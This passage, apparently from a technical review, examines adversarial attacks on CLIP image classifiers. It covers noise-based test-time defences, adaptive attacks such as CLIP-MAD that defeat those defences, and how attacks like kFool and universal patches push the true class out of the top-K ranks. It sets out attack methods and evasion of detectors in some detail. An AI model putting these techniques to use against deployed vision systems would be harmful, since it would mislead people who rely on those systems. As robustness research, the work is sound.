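| TTC | 39.2 | 20.6 | 59.8 / 56.0 |

Noise of this strength hardly helps by itself, so nearly all of TTC's gain comes from the PGD steps. More steps help against stronger attacks but lower accuracy on clean images, which fell on ImageNet from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the attacker's budget is unknown, as it usually is.

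TTC improves accuracy less on adversarially fine-tuned encoders. At 1/255, it raised TeCoA's average accuracy from 26.5% to 29.1% and FARE's from 20.0% to 33.9%. Fine-tuned encoders respond so weakly to noise that Xing and colleagues had to compute τ with the original CLIP encoder. This probably also limits how far a counterattack can move the embedding.

### How well weak noise separates clean from attacked images

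Changing the threshold shows how much the drifts of clean and attacked images overlap. The next table gives TTC's accuracy with two steps against attacks at 1/255, again averaged over 16 datasets.

| Threshold for τ | Attacked (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.10 | 18.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.15 | 31.8 | 61.0 |
| 0.20 | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.30 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| 0.40 | 44.5 | 47.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.30 gains 12 points on attacked images but loses 7 on clean ones, so τ does not separate the two groups cleanly. If it did, some threshold would give nearly the highest value in both columns.

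The problem arises partly because typical drift varies between datasets. Two-step TTC gave the same clean accuracy as random noise alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, EuroSAT and PCAM, so almost no clean image from these datasets can have triggered the counterattack. Raising the threshold to 0.40 increased accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 28.8% to 52.4%, which means that many of these images had not triggered it before either. Clean ImageNet images drift less, and Xing and colleagues attribute the large loss of accuracy on ImageNet to this. A clean ImageNet image can therefore look more "falsely stable" than an attacked CIFAR-10 image.

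TTC raised clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images from 42.6% to 53.2%, exactly as random noise did. This gain is unrelated to detecting attacks, but it offsets losses on other datasets, so average clean accuracy can understate those losses.

Brahma and Biswas's method, Defend-CLIP, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Over 15 datasets, it averaged 48.7% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, compared with 21.5% for TTC. Their clean accuracies were similar (60.9% and 60.1%). Defend-CLIP changes both the test and the correction, so better detection does not explain all of the gain. On clean Food-101 images, Defend-CLIP's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 83.9% for undefended CLIP.

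### Strong noise reverses the order

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) extended the measurement to much stronger noise. The main experiments use 100-step PGD at 4/255 to attack a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a large public collection of image-text pairs. They cover eight datasets: Caltech-101, Oxford Pets, Flowers-102, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, DTD, EuroSAT and UCF101.

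Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images drifted slightly less than those of clean images, as in the TTC experiments. Under stronger noise, they drifted much more. This reversal also appeared with OpenAI's original ViT-L/14, with attacks at 1/255 and 8/255, and on ImageNet and four of its variants. Gaussian noise produced the same pattern, and strong colour and geometric changes also moved the embeddings of attacked images further than those of clean ones.

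The reversal also occurred with attacks that only maximise the change in the image encoder's features, so it does not depend on the attacker using the true label. Label leakage may raise accuracy after a defence corrects the image, but it cannot be the only source of this drift signal.

Malik and colleagues also added noise of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 48/255 to attacked images and compared the resulting embeddings with those of clean images. As the noise grew, the average cosine similarity to the clean embeddings rose and the Euclidean distance fell, and both approached the values for clean images with added noise. The attacked embeddings thus come to resemble those of noisy clean images, which also move when the noise is strong.

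Noise of 48/255 removes most of the attack's effect but preserves most of the information about the class. Adding it to every image raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to about 65.5%, a figure inferred from the reported average of 63.0% for the two. At this noise level, the convergence therefore can't be explained by noise simply making all images look alike.

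The strength of the noise seems to matter more than its distribution. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31/255, gave 60.4% on attacked images. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 had a similar effect, and its standard deviation is also similar, at about 28/255.

### Drift gating

Malik and colleagues use the reversal to decide when to apply an existing defence. They add noise of up to 24/255 and measure the drift. If it exceeds 0.85, they apply the defence. Otherwise, they classify the original image with plain CLIP. TTC does the opposite and counterattacks when drift is low. The two thresholds are not comparable, because the noise levels differ and the formula in *Beyond False Stability* does not divide by the embedding's length.

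The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight datasets. The AOM defence moves an embedding towards the average of its noisy copies and beyond it. Here it averages ten copies and moves the embedding 1.4 times the distance to that average.

| Defence | When it acts | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| TTC | always | 21.3 | 70.9 |
| TTC | low drift, noise of 2/255 | 61.7 | 69.7 |
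| TTC | high drift, noise of 24/255 | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| AOM | always | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| AOM | high drift, noise of 24/255 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The strong-noise test improves on TTC's own test almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms on clean images. It selected fewer than a tenth of them for a counterattack, while TTC's test selected more than a quarter. Both tests select nearly all the attacked images that TTC can correct, since TTC's accuracy on attacked images falls by little more than a percentage point when either test is used to choose which images to counterattack.

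These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Malik and colleagues chose the noise level and the threshold on the same eight datasets. The gate also raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy on ImageNet and its variants, by 10.1 points to 66.2% with TTC and by 5.5 points to 67.6% with AOM.

### Do attacked images lie in an unusual region?

In Malik and colleagues' geometric interpretation of the reversal, clean images occupy a broad region of embedding space, and an attack moves an image's embedding into a small, fragile pocket outside it. Weak noise leaves the embedding inside the pocket, while strong noise pushes it out and back towards the clean region.

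A simpler account can explain the drift under strong noise. Let d be the displacement caused by the attack, and let w be the shift that strong noise causes in the clean image's embedding u. If the noise wipes out the attack's effect, the attacked embedding starts at u + d and ends at u + w. Its drift is w − d, and

‖w − d‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖d‖² − 2w·d.

The attacked image's squared drift exceeds the clean image's, ‖w‖², whenever w·d is less than ‖d‖²/2, where w is the clean embedding's displacement under noise and d is its displacement under the attack. This condition holds unless noise moves the clean embedding at least half as far in the attack's direction as the attack did. In a hypothetical case where w and d are perpendicular and have lengths 0.5 and 0.9, the clean image drifts by 0.5 and the attacked one by 1.03.

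In this calculation, the attacked embedding u + d could lie among the embeddings of ordinary photographs and still drift far when noise is added, because noise easily destroys the pixel pattern that put it there. Drift depends on how the encoder behaves near a particular image, so two images with the same embedding can have different drifts.

Malik and colleagues cite adversarially trained models in support of the pocket account. Clean and attacked images drifted almost equally in FARE and in DeltaCLIP-L, a model trained on DataComp-1B with adversarial examples. But the simpler account also predicts this, because adversarial training shortens d, and when d is close to zero, clean and attacked images must have nearly the same drift.

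Cosine similarities and distances to clean embeddings are better evidence that attacked embeddings return to the clean region than a two-dimensional plot of the shifts. Under strong noise, the shifts of clean and attacked images overlap in the plot, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign of return. But if each shift starts from the image's own embedding, two images with different starting points can shift equally and still end up in different places.

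False stability is harder to explain unless the encoder behaves unusually near the attacked image. Attacks may lengthen the embedding before it is scaled, which would lower relative drift even if the noise moved the embedding just as far. But Malik and colleagues found slightly lower drift using a formula that doesn't divide by the embedding's length, so if their code follows the formula, length cannot be the whole explanation. The encoder may respond less to pixel noise around an attacked image, but that wouldn't show that the embedding lies outside the clean region.

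Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by finding ordinary photographs whose embeddings are very close to those of attacked images and measuring how far those embeddings drift under added noise. If they drift like those of other clean images, the fragility comes from the attacked pixels. If no ordinary photographs have such embeddings, the case that attacked embeddings lie in an unusual region becomes much stronger.

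### Attacks that remain stable

Some attacked images are as stable as clean ones. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to compute a single perturbation that makes other models assign many different images to a class the attacker chooses. They then tested whether a defender could recognise the perturbed images by comparing their CLIP embeddings before and after six kinds of transformation: JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips, affine distortion and perspective distortion. The similarity scores of clean and perturbed images overlapped heavily under all six.

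This result conflicts with the separation that Malik and colleagues found under colour and geometric changes, probably because the perturbations were computed differently. Xu and colleagues optimised theirs to keep working when the image changes in scale, rotation or position. Ordinary PGD does not do this, so its attacks are typically unstable under transformations, but not every attacked image is unstable.

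The experiment provides weaker evidence about random noise, which was not among the six transformations. The perturbation was also shared across images and had a budget of 16/255 or more. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, reduced the attack's success rate from 79.1% to 18.7% on an ImageNet classifier and from 98.5% to 48.8% on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Noise may still reveal some perturbations that survive blurring and rotation, but DiffPure's denoising step also contributes to these reductions, so they do not establish that a drift test would work.

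### When the attacker expects the test

The attacks used to evaluate TTC and drift gating target plain CLIP. Malik and colleagues tried four, including C&W and a version of PGD that averages over randomness. The average of clean and attacked accuracy stayed above 70% for all three gated defences, so the signal is not specific to one attack algorithm. None of the four attacks is designed to evade the gate. Malik and colleagues consider this acceptable because the gate only detects attacks and leaves the defence unchanged. But an attacked image that the gate fails to detect goes straight to plain CLIP, whose accuracy on such images is close to zero.

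Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about TTC may be able to defeat it, but they report no accuracy for that case. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that six recent test-time defences of this kind for CLIP fail even under basic attacks that take the defence into account. All six use a measurement that supposedly differs between clean and attacked images to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction.

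The paper identifies this assumption as the shared weakness and introduces CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), a family of attacks designed to break it. On 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of several test-time defences. TTC and drift gating both rely on the same assumption, so their published accuracies are poor estimates of how they would perform against an attacker who knows how they work.

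The drift measurements remain valid for the attacks used to produce them, and they show that strong noise can undo much of the displacement caused by ordinary PGD. But a detector's threshold must also hold for attacked images designed to resemble clean ones. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* indicates that attackers can produce such images without computing full gradients through the defence.

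## Why the true class can fall out of the top K

An attack that makes CLIP misclassify an image may leave the true class in second place or push it far down the ranking. Its rank depends on how the class text vectors are arranged around the image embedding and on what the attack optimises.

### The exact condition

Let m_j = u·(t_y − t_j) be the margin of the true class y over competitor j on the clean image, and let an attack add a vector d to the embedding. The margin then becomes

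m_j − d·(t_j − t_y).

The product d·(t_j − t_y) is the gain of class j on the true class, and class j overtakes y when its gain exceeds m_j. The true class leaves the top K when at least K competitors have negative margins, that is, when

the number of classes j with d·(t_j − t_y) > m_j is at least K.

With K = 1, falling out of the top K is ordinary misclassification. CLIP rescales u + d to length 1 before comparing it with the text embeddings, but this doesn't change the ranks. All lengths of d below are measured before rescaling.

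The boundary between the true class y and a competitor j lies at a distance of m_j divided by the length of t_j − t_y. For y to fall out of the top K, the embedding must cross K of these boundaries, so it must move at least the distance to the K-th nearest one. It usually has to move further, because the shortest way across one boundary is rarely the shortest way across the others. However, any K competitors can push y out, and with 1,000 classes there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five.

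### The direction of a cross-entropy attack

Written in terms of the similarities, the cross-entropy loss that an untargeted attack usually maximises is

−s_y/T + log[exp(s_1/T) + … + exp(s_C/T)].

Since s_j = u·t_j, its gradient with respect to the embedding is

g = (p_1t_1 + … + p_Ct_C − t_y) / T.

The attack therefore pushes the embedding towards the probability-weighted mean of the class text vectors and away from t_y. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the same gradient can be written as

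g = [(1 − p_y) / T] × (c − t_y),

where c is the mean of the competitors' text vectors, each weighted by its share of the probability that does not belong to y.

The same formula applies after the image is misclassified. The factor 1 − p_y is about one half when the true class ties with a single strong competitor w, and it approaches 1 as the true class falls further behind. By then c is close to t_w, so the gradient approaches (t_w − t_y)/T, which is not zero. A larger gradient does not make PGD's steps larger, but the gradient always gives the attack a direction in which to continue.

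However, the attacker can change only the pixels, so they cannot move the embedding freely. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, a small PGD step moves the embedding roughly in the direction J sign(Jᵀg). This direction raises the loss but may differ considerably from g. The calculations below assume that the encoder lets the embedding move in the chosen direction.

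### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a list has 100 classes whose text vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one another. On a clean image, the true class y leads five competitors by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.045 and 0.05, and the other 94 classes are too far behind to matter. The attack moves the embedding by a(t_w − t_y), towards the nearest competitor w and away from the true class.

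The gain of w is a times the squared length of t_w − t_y, which is 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. For any other competitor j, the gain is a times

(t_w − t_y)·(t_j − t_y) = (t_w·t_j − t_w·t_y) + (1 − t_y·t_j) = 0 + 0.3.

Moving towards t_w raises the similarities of j and y equally, so the gap between them narrows only because the embedding also moves away from t_y. The gap between the true class and every other competitor therefore narrows at half the rate of the gap between the true class and w, even though the attack does not target those competitors.

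| Competitor | Clean margin | Gain per unit of a | Value of a at which it overtakes | Rank of the true class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.020 | 0.6 | 0.033 | 2 |
| Second | 0.030 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 3 |
| Third | 0.040 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 5 |
| Fifth | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 6 |

The top-1 prediction changes at a ≈ 0.033, when the embedding has moved 0.026. The true class leaves the top five at a ≈ 0.167, when the embedding has moved 0.129, five times as far. Even this longer move turns the embedding by less than 7.5 degrees.

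Most of the increase in loss comes after the first misclassification. At T = 0.01, the loss is 0.2 on the clean image, 0.8 when w ties with the true class and 8.0 when the true class leaves the top five. At that last point, w has 99.5% of the probability and the true class has about 1 part in 3,000. The fifth competitor has the same small probability as the true class, so it has almost no influence on the gradient. The cross-entropy attack lowers the rank of the true class only as a side effect of pushing the embedding away from t_y.

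A real cross-entropy attack pushes toward every competitor in proportion to its probability, so it does not aim only at w from the start. On the clean image, w has 61% of the competitors' combined probability and the second competitor has 22%, and w's share grows as the attack proceeds. If each small step follows these changing weights, the true class loses first place at a ≈ 0.040 and leaves the top five at a ≈ 0.165, where a is now the sum of the steps. The straight move is therefore a good approximation for when the true class leaves the top five.

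### Related classes sink together

Real class names vary in how similar they are to one another. Suppose the second competitor is a near-synonym of the true class, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to t_y and still 0.7 to the others. Its gain per unit of a is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so it catches up one sixth as fast as before. With a margin of 0.03, it would overtake at a = 0.6 instead of 0.1.

The unrelated classes gain on the near-synonym at 0.25 per unit of a, almost as fast as they gain on the true class, so the two related classes fall in the ranking together. At a = 0.167, the true class is still fifth. It leaves the top five when another unrelated class overtakes it, which would happen at a = 0.2 if that class had a clean margin of 0.06.

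A near-synonym can even fall further behind the true class. If its similarity to w is 0.64 and the true class's is 0.7, moving towards w helps the true class more, and the near-synonym's gain on the true class is −0.06 + 0.05 = −0.01 per unit of a.

The competitor with the smallest margin is also not always the easiest to reach. A near-synonym with a margin of 0.02 has its boundary at a distance of 0.063, because t_j − t_y is only 0.316 long. An unrelated class with a margin of 0.03 has its boundary at 0.039. If an attack targets the near-synonym anyway, the near-synonym gains slowly on the true class, and the unrelated classes gain half as fast. The most likely result is a swap between two similar labels at the top of the list.

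In ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the class predicted after an attack can be one that ranked high or low beforehand. In *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks* (2022), one attacked photograph of a green snake was classified as "green mamba", the classifier's second choice before the attack. Another was classified as "baseball", which had ranked 117th. A class can also rank high without being similar in meaning to the true class, as when "hay" was the second choice for a photograph of a harvester.

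*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) proposed separate measures for the winning class and the displaced one. "New Label Old Rank" is the winning class's rank before the attack, and "Old Label New Rank" is the original prediction's rank after it. In the worked example, New Label Old Rank stays at 2 for w, while Old Label New Rank for the true class goes from 2 to 6 as the attack continues. If CLIP classified the clean image correctly, only Old Label New Rank determines top-K accuracy.

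Choosing a distant target class does not guarantee that the true class falls far. Ganeshan and colleagues observed that attacks towards the least likely class often leave the original label with a comparatively high probability. The gradient suggests a reason. A targeted cross-entropy attack towards class v pushes the embedding in the direction

t_v − (p_1t_1 + … + p_Ct_C),

which leads away from whichever classes currently have the most probability. At first this is mainly the true class. Once another competitor draws level with it, the attack pushes both down, so the true class can stay near the top of the remaining classes. The gradient also shrinks to zero as the probability of v approaches 1.

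### Stopping at the first boundary

Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, such as FAB and DeepFool, normally leave the true class in second place. It can rank third if the embedding crosses two decision boundaries that lie close together.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, used 10,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks classified correctly. They measured the share of images whose original label fell out of the top K after an attack, for several values of K up to 100. DeepFool never pushed the label below third place and almost always swapped the top two. The area under the curve of this share against K is larger when an attack pushes more labels further down. It was 0.02 for DeepFool on every network, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for PGD with a budget of 10 colour steps out of 255.

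This comparison does not separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of perturbation size, because DeepFool had no fixed budget. The C&W result is more surprising because its area was also 0.02, even though Mopuri and colleagues used a variant intended to give the original label a poor rank, with an average perturbation comparable to those of the other attacks. They mention a stronger version separately, so the result may depend on the settings.

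There is indirect evidence from CLIP itself. Liu and colleagues tested R-TPT, a defence that adjusts the text prompt for each image, with ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its average accuracy over six datasets was 59.5% against FAB, 55.6% against C&W and 45.0% against APGD-CE. One would expect this if FAB leaves embeddings closer to their original decision regions, where a small correction is enough. However, the researchers did not record the true class's rank, and the perturbations may also differ in how easily the defence's transformations disrupt them.

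The choice of loss affects how far an attack moves a network's features, even when the budget and number of steps are the same. Ganeshan and colleagues gave each attack ten steps and a budget of 8/255, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the clean and attacked features that a ResNet-152 passes to its final layer. The average distance was 0.49 for PGD with cross-entropy and 0.37 for PGD with the C&W loss. Their own attack, FDA, which disrupts the features at every layer, reached 0.81. The gap between the two PGD attacks was smaller on Inception-V3, another convolutional network, where cross-entropy gave 0.51 and the C&W loss gave 0.41.

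AutoAttack's second loss contains some information about rank. The untargeted form of DLR, as Croce and Hein define it, is

−(z_y − highest competing logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classification is correct. It is between 0 and 1 if the true class is second, and exactly 1 if it is third. A value above 1 means the true class has left the top three. Maximising this loss can therefore favour pushing the true class below third place, but AutoAttack itself uses a targeted version with a different denominator.

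### High loss and low rank are different goals

The shortest move that causes a misclassification and the shortest move that pushes the true class out of the top K are in different directions. The next table compares four directions in the worked example. Its last two columns give the rank of the true class and the loss at T = 0.01 after the embedding has moved by 0.08.

| Direction away from the true class | Distance to lose first place | Distance to leave the top five | Rank at 0.08 | Loss at 0.08 |
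|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the nearest competitor | 0.026 | 0.129 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Towards the mean of all 99 competitors | 0.036 | 0.091 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Towards the mean of the five nearest | 0.033 | 0.083 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Shortest way out of the top five | 0.043 | 0.072 | 6 | 2.6 |

The direction that raises the loss most lowers the true class's rank least. It gives w a large lead over the true class, which raises the loss, but the size of that lead does not help push the true class out of the top five. The shortest move that does so takes the embedding towards the third, fourth and fifth nearest competitors, with weights of about 19%, 33% and 48%. The two nearest competitors need no weight because they overtake the true class anyway as the embedding moves away from t_y.

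Along this shortest path, the true class still has about 11% of the probability when it leaves the top five. Along the path towards w, its probability falls below that level while the class still ranks second. A low probability therefore doesn't imply a low rank, and an attack that maximises cross-entropy within a fixed budget may miss top-K failures that are possible within the same budget.

Changing the temperature T used in the attack is one way to change the direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack on ordinary classifiers that multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax, which is equivalent to dividing T by that constant.

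If the temperature T is 1 instead of CLIP's usual 0.01, each of the 100 classes in the example has close to 1% of the probability, so the attack initially moves the embedding towards the mean of all the competitors. In the table, the embedding has to move further than at T = 0.01 to be misclassified, but less far to push the true class out of the top five. If the attack code of Xing and colleagues omits the temperature, as their softmax formula does, it may produce a different distribution of ranks from an attack at T = 0.01, even where both reduce top-1 accuracy to nearly zero.

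FAB does not depend on the scale of the logits. It uses the gradients of differences between logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying all logits by a positive constant does not change FAB's output.

### kFool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, extended DeepFool so that it looks for a small perturbation that removes the true class from the top k. A step towards one boundary can take the image away from another. Their attack, kFool, therefore chooses a direction that reduces the sum of the distances to k boundaries:

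1. Select the k highest-scoring competitors.
2. For each competitor i, compute the true class's lead f_i in logits and the gradient w_i of this lead with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide each gradient by its length and add up the results to get w_b = w_1/‖w_1‖ + … + w_k/‖w_k‖. Divide each lead by the same length and add these up to get f_b.
4. Move the image in the direction opposite to w_b by a distance of |f_b|/‖w_b‖.
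5. Repeat until the true class is outside the top k.

Dividing each gradient by its length gives each boundary the same weight, however steeply the scores change near it. With k = 2, w_b bisects the angle between the two gradients. When the limit is on the largest pixel change, kFool changes every pixel value by the same amount and uses only the signs of w_b to choose whether each value goes up or down.

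In the worked example, all the differences between text vectors have the same length, so the equivalent direction for the embedding points towards the mean of the five nearest competitors. Moving the embedding 0.083 in this direction pushes the true class out of the top five, compared with 0.129 when moving towards w alone. Equal weights are simple to compute but not optimal, since the shortest move that pushes the true class out of the top five is 0.072.

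One step is not enough in the example. It has length 0.062 and lowers each of the five margins by 0.037, their average. Two competitors are then ahead, so the true class is third. The five margins now add up to zero, so if the scores are exactly linear and the attack recomputes the margins here, the formula gives a next step of length zero, even though the true class is still in the top five. Real networks have curved boundaries, so exact cancellation is unlikely. Tursynbek and colleagues report that kFool succeeded on nearly all images for ordinary classifiers.

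### Objectives based on the K-th competitor

An objective can also express the exit condition directly. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBAK*, developed an attack for an adversary who sees a classifier's probabilities but not its weights. Let v be the class with the K-th highest probability among all classes except the true one. The untargeted attack succeeds when

F = p_v − p_y > 0.

At least K competitors then score higher than the true class, which means at least K margins are negative. When K = 1, F compares the true class with its strongest competitor, as the untargeted C&W loss does with logits.

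To estimate the gradient, GSBAK adds low-frequency noise patterns to the image and records how the probabilities change. It then moves the image along the estimated gradient until F changes sign. From there, it searches along a semicircular path for another boundary point closer to the original image, and repeats these steps from that point. The targeted version is much harder because the top K must be a set of classes chosen in advance. With 100 classes and K = 5, each of the five chosen classes must have a higher probability than each of the other 95, giving 475 conditions.

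The K-th competitor helps identify the smallest shift that pushes the true class out of the top K. Suppose an attacker could move the embedding freely and always raised the K-th competitor's similarity relative to the true class's. In the worked example, the attacker would push only on the fifth competitor until it caught up with the fourth. The attacker would then split the push between those two until they caught up with the third, and all three would overtake the true class together. This procedure reaches the nearest point at which the true class leaves the top five, at a distance of 0.072.

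Using probabilities at CLIP's temperature changes the direction. On the clean image, the true class has 82% of the probability and the fifth competitor has 0.6%, so the easiest way to raise F is to lower p_y, much as a cross-entropy attack does. If w then takes nearly all the probability, p_v and p_y are both close to zero, and an attacker who relies on queries can hardly measure their difference. Taking logarithms would solve this, because log p_v − log p_y equals (s_v − s_y)/T.

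*TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke et al., 2021) attacks systems that assign several labels to an image. When there is only one true label, the attack requires its score to be no higher than the (k + 1)-th highest score overall. While the true class is in the top k, the (k + 1)-th highest score belongs to its k-th highest-scoring competitor, so this condition matches the one above except for ties. *TkML-AP* turns the condition into a loss equal to the remaining gap between the two scores, or zero if there is none, and adds a penalty for the size of the perturbation.

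Because the (k + 1)-th class can change abruptly, they replace the gap to it with the average gap to all classes from rank k + 1 downwards. This average is never smaller than the original gap and is easier to optimise. With 100 classes and k = 5, it covers 95 classes, so in the worked example the push would be almost exactly towards the mean of all the competitors. The smoother objective is therefore less precise than the original condition.

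kFool and the attack by Hu, Ke and colleagues both stop once the true class leaves the chosen top k. Because they also keep the perturbation as small as possible, they typically leave the true class just below rank k. On CIFAR-10, for example, kFool with k = 3 pushed the true class out of the top five for only about 5% of images. A success rate for one value of K is therefore weak evidence about larger values, unless the attack continues after it has succeeded.

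## Measurements of top-K failure

Under attack, zero-shot CLIP's top-5 accuracy can fall to the level of random guessing. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, using a visible patch instead of an invisible perturbation. They pasted the same 38-by-38-pixel patch over the bottom right corner of every image, covering 3% of its area.

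They computed the patch from 1,000 Flickr30k photographs and their 5,000 captions, without using any class names. For each photograph, the algorithm finds the ten wrong captions that CLIP matches best and adjusts the patch so that all ten score higher than the right ones. It also does the reverse, matching each caption with wrong photographs.

### Top-5 accuracy with a patch

The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy in percent on three classification datasets. AdvCLIP is an earlier method that uses a generative network to produce the patch. The "random order" column gives the accuracy of a classifier that ranks the classes at random.

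| Dataset | Random order | Model | No attack | AdvCLIP patch | Patch by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1 / 0.5 | ViT-B/16 | 62.4 / 86.7 | 6.0 / 14.8 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| | | ViT-B/32 | 57.5 / 83.6 | 8.0 / 27.4 | 1.7 / 5.4 |
| | | ViT-L/14 | 69.7 / 90.2 | 1.5 / 7.6 | 0.6 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 / 5 | ViT-B/16 | 66.6 / 88.5 | 8.9 / 45.0 | 1.6 / 5.8 |
| | | ViT-B/32 | 62.3 / 87.0 | 31.9 / 51.8 | 7.2 / 17.8 |
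| | | ViT-L/14 | 75.7 / 93.1 | 7.4 / 32.3 | 6.6 / 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 / 50 | ViT-B/16 | 90.1 / 99.1 | 81.9 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 53.0 |
| | | ViT-B/32 | 88.3 / 99.2 | 64.5 / 96.5 | 15.1 / 68.7 |
| | | ViT-L/14 | 95.2 / 99.5 | 73.9 / 98.0 | 20.8 / 70.6 |

With the newer patch, ViT-B/16 is close to the random level on all three datasets, but its rankings may not be random. If the patch made CLIP rank the classes in the same order for every image, the top five would always be the same five classes. On a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, exactly 0.5% of the images would belong to one of them, which is also the random level.

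Zheng and colleagues conclude that datasets with fewer classes are harder to attack because their decision boundaries are further apart. For ViT-B/16, random guessing accounts for almost all of the higher top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other two models support the conclusion better. ViT-B/32, for example, stays 18.7 points above random guessing on CIFAR-10 but only 4.9 points above on ImageNet.

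Top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to top-5 accuracy in these results. On CIFAR-100, the two patches left ViT-L/14 with similar top-1 accuracies of 7.4% and 6.6%, but its top-5 accuracy was 32.3% with one and 15.4% with the other. A patch that reduces top-1 accuracy more can also reduce top-5 accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, a variant of the newer patch, optimised for only one direction of matching, reduced ViT-B/32's top-1 accuracy to 10.9% and its top-5 accuracy to 81.1%, while the original version reduced them to 15.1% and 68.7%.

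These figures can't substitute for top-5 accuracy under PGD at 1/255 or 4/255, because a patch can change its pixels by any amount, and a patch shared by all images can't be tailored to each image's true class.

### Ranking captions instead of classes

Image-text retrieval provides evidence about smaller perturbations. In one form of this task, CLIP ranks captions for an image. Recall at K is the share of images with at least one correct caption in the top K.

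Zheng and colleagues also computed a single perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 10/255 and added it to all the images. The table gives recall at 1, 5 and 10 as percentages. The Flickr30k test set has 1,000 images and the COCO test set has 5,000.

| Collection | Model | No attack | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | ViT-B/16 | 82.2 / 96.7 / 98.9 | 38.8 / 62.3 / 71.8 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 78.6 / 94.9 / 98.3 | 41.0 / 64.0 / 70.7 |
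| | ViT-L/14 | 85.3 / 97.4 / 99.2 | 42.4 / 64.1 / 69.3 |
| COCO | ViT-B/16 | 52.4 / 76.8 / 84.7 | 15.8 / 31.8 / 40.0 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 50.2 / 75.0 / 83.5 | 17.7 / 32.6 / 41.0 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 56.3 / 79.4 / 86.6 | 16.3 / 31.3 / 38.5 |

After the perturbation, ViT-B/16 ranked a wrong caption first for 61.2% of the Flickr30k images. In just over half of these failures, a correct caption still ranked second to tenth. On COCO, this was true of only 29% of the failures, probably because COCO is larger and has more captions that can outrank the correct ones.

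Perturbations limited by Euclidean length did more damage. The limit allowed an average (root-mean-square) change of about 5 colour steps per pixel value, with no separate limit on any one value. ViT-B/32's recall at 10 on Flickr30k fell to 32.2%, compared with 70.7% in the table.

Perturbations computed separately for each image are more effective. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 CLIP with ten-step PGD at 8/255, which reduced recall at 1 on COCO from 46.2% to 0.1%. Recall at 1 does not measure how far below first place the correct captions ranked.

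Caption ranks are only a rough guide to class ranks. An image usually has about five correct captions, and it counts as a failure at K only if K wrong captions outrank the best of them, which makes failure harder. But captions written for other photographs may describe the image almost as well, so the margins can be very small even without an attack.

In the opposite form of the task, CLIP ranks images for a given caption. Suppose a perturbation shifts every image embedding by the same vector c. Before rescaling to length 1, the lead of image i over image k for a caption with embedding t is

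(u_i + c)·t − (u_k + c)·t = (u_i − u_k)·t.

The shift cancels out when CLIP ranks images, so their order stays the same, but it can change how CLIP ranks captions or classes for one image because c·t differs from text to text.

Zheng and colleagues observed this difference with a patch optimised only to disrupt the search for captions. On Flickr30k, the patch cut ViT-B/16's recall at 10 from 98.9% to 7.4% for captions, but only from 91.9% to 62.4% for images. Recall in the search for images can therefore remain fairly high even when the true class has fallen far down the list. They optimised their global perturbations to disrupt the search for images, so a perturbation optimised to disrupt the search for captions might lower the recalls in the table further.

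### Rank distributions in ordinary classifiers

Experiments on ordinary classifiers show that ranks can be distributed very differently at the same top-1 accuracy. Tursynbek and colleagues compared their kFool attack with the fast gradient sign method, whose budget they set so that about 90% of images were misclassified. For each K from 1 to 5, they reported the share of images whose originally predicted class left the top K. The differences between successive shares give the following distribution of ranks, in percent.

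| Rank of the original class after the attack | Handwritten digits (LeNet) | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 10 |
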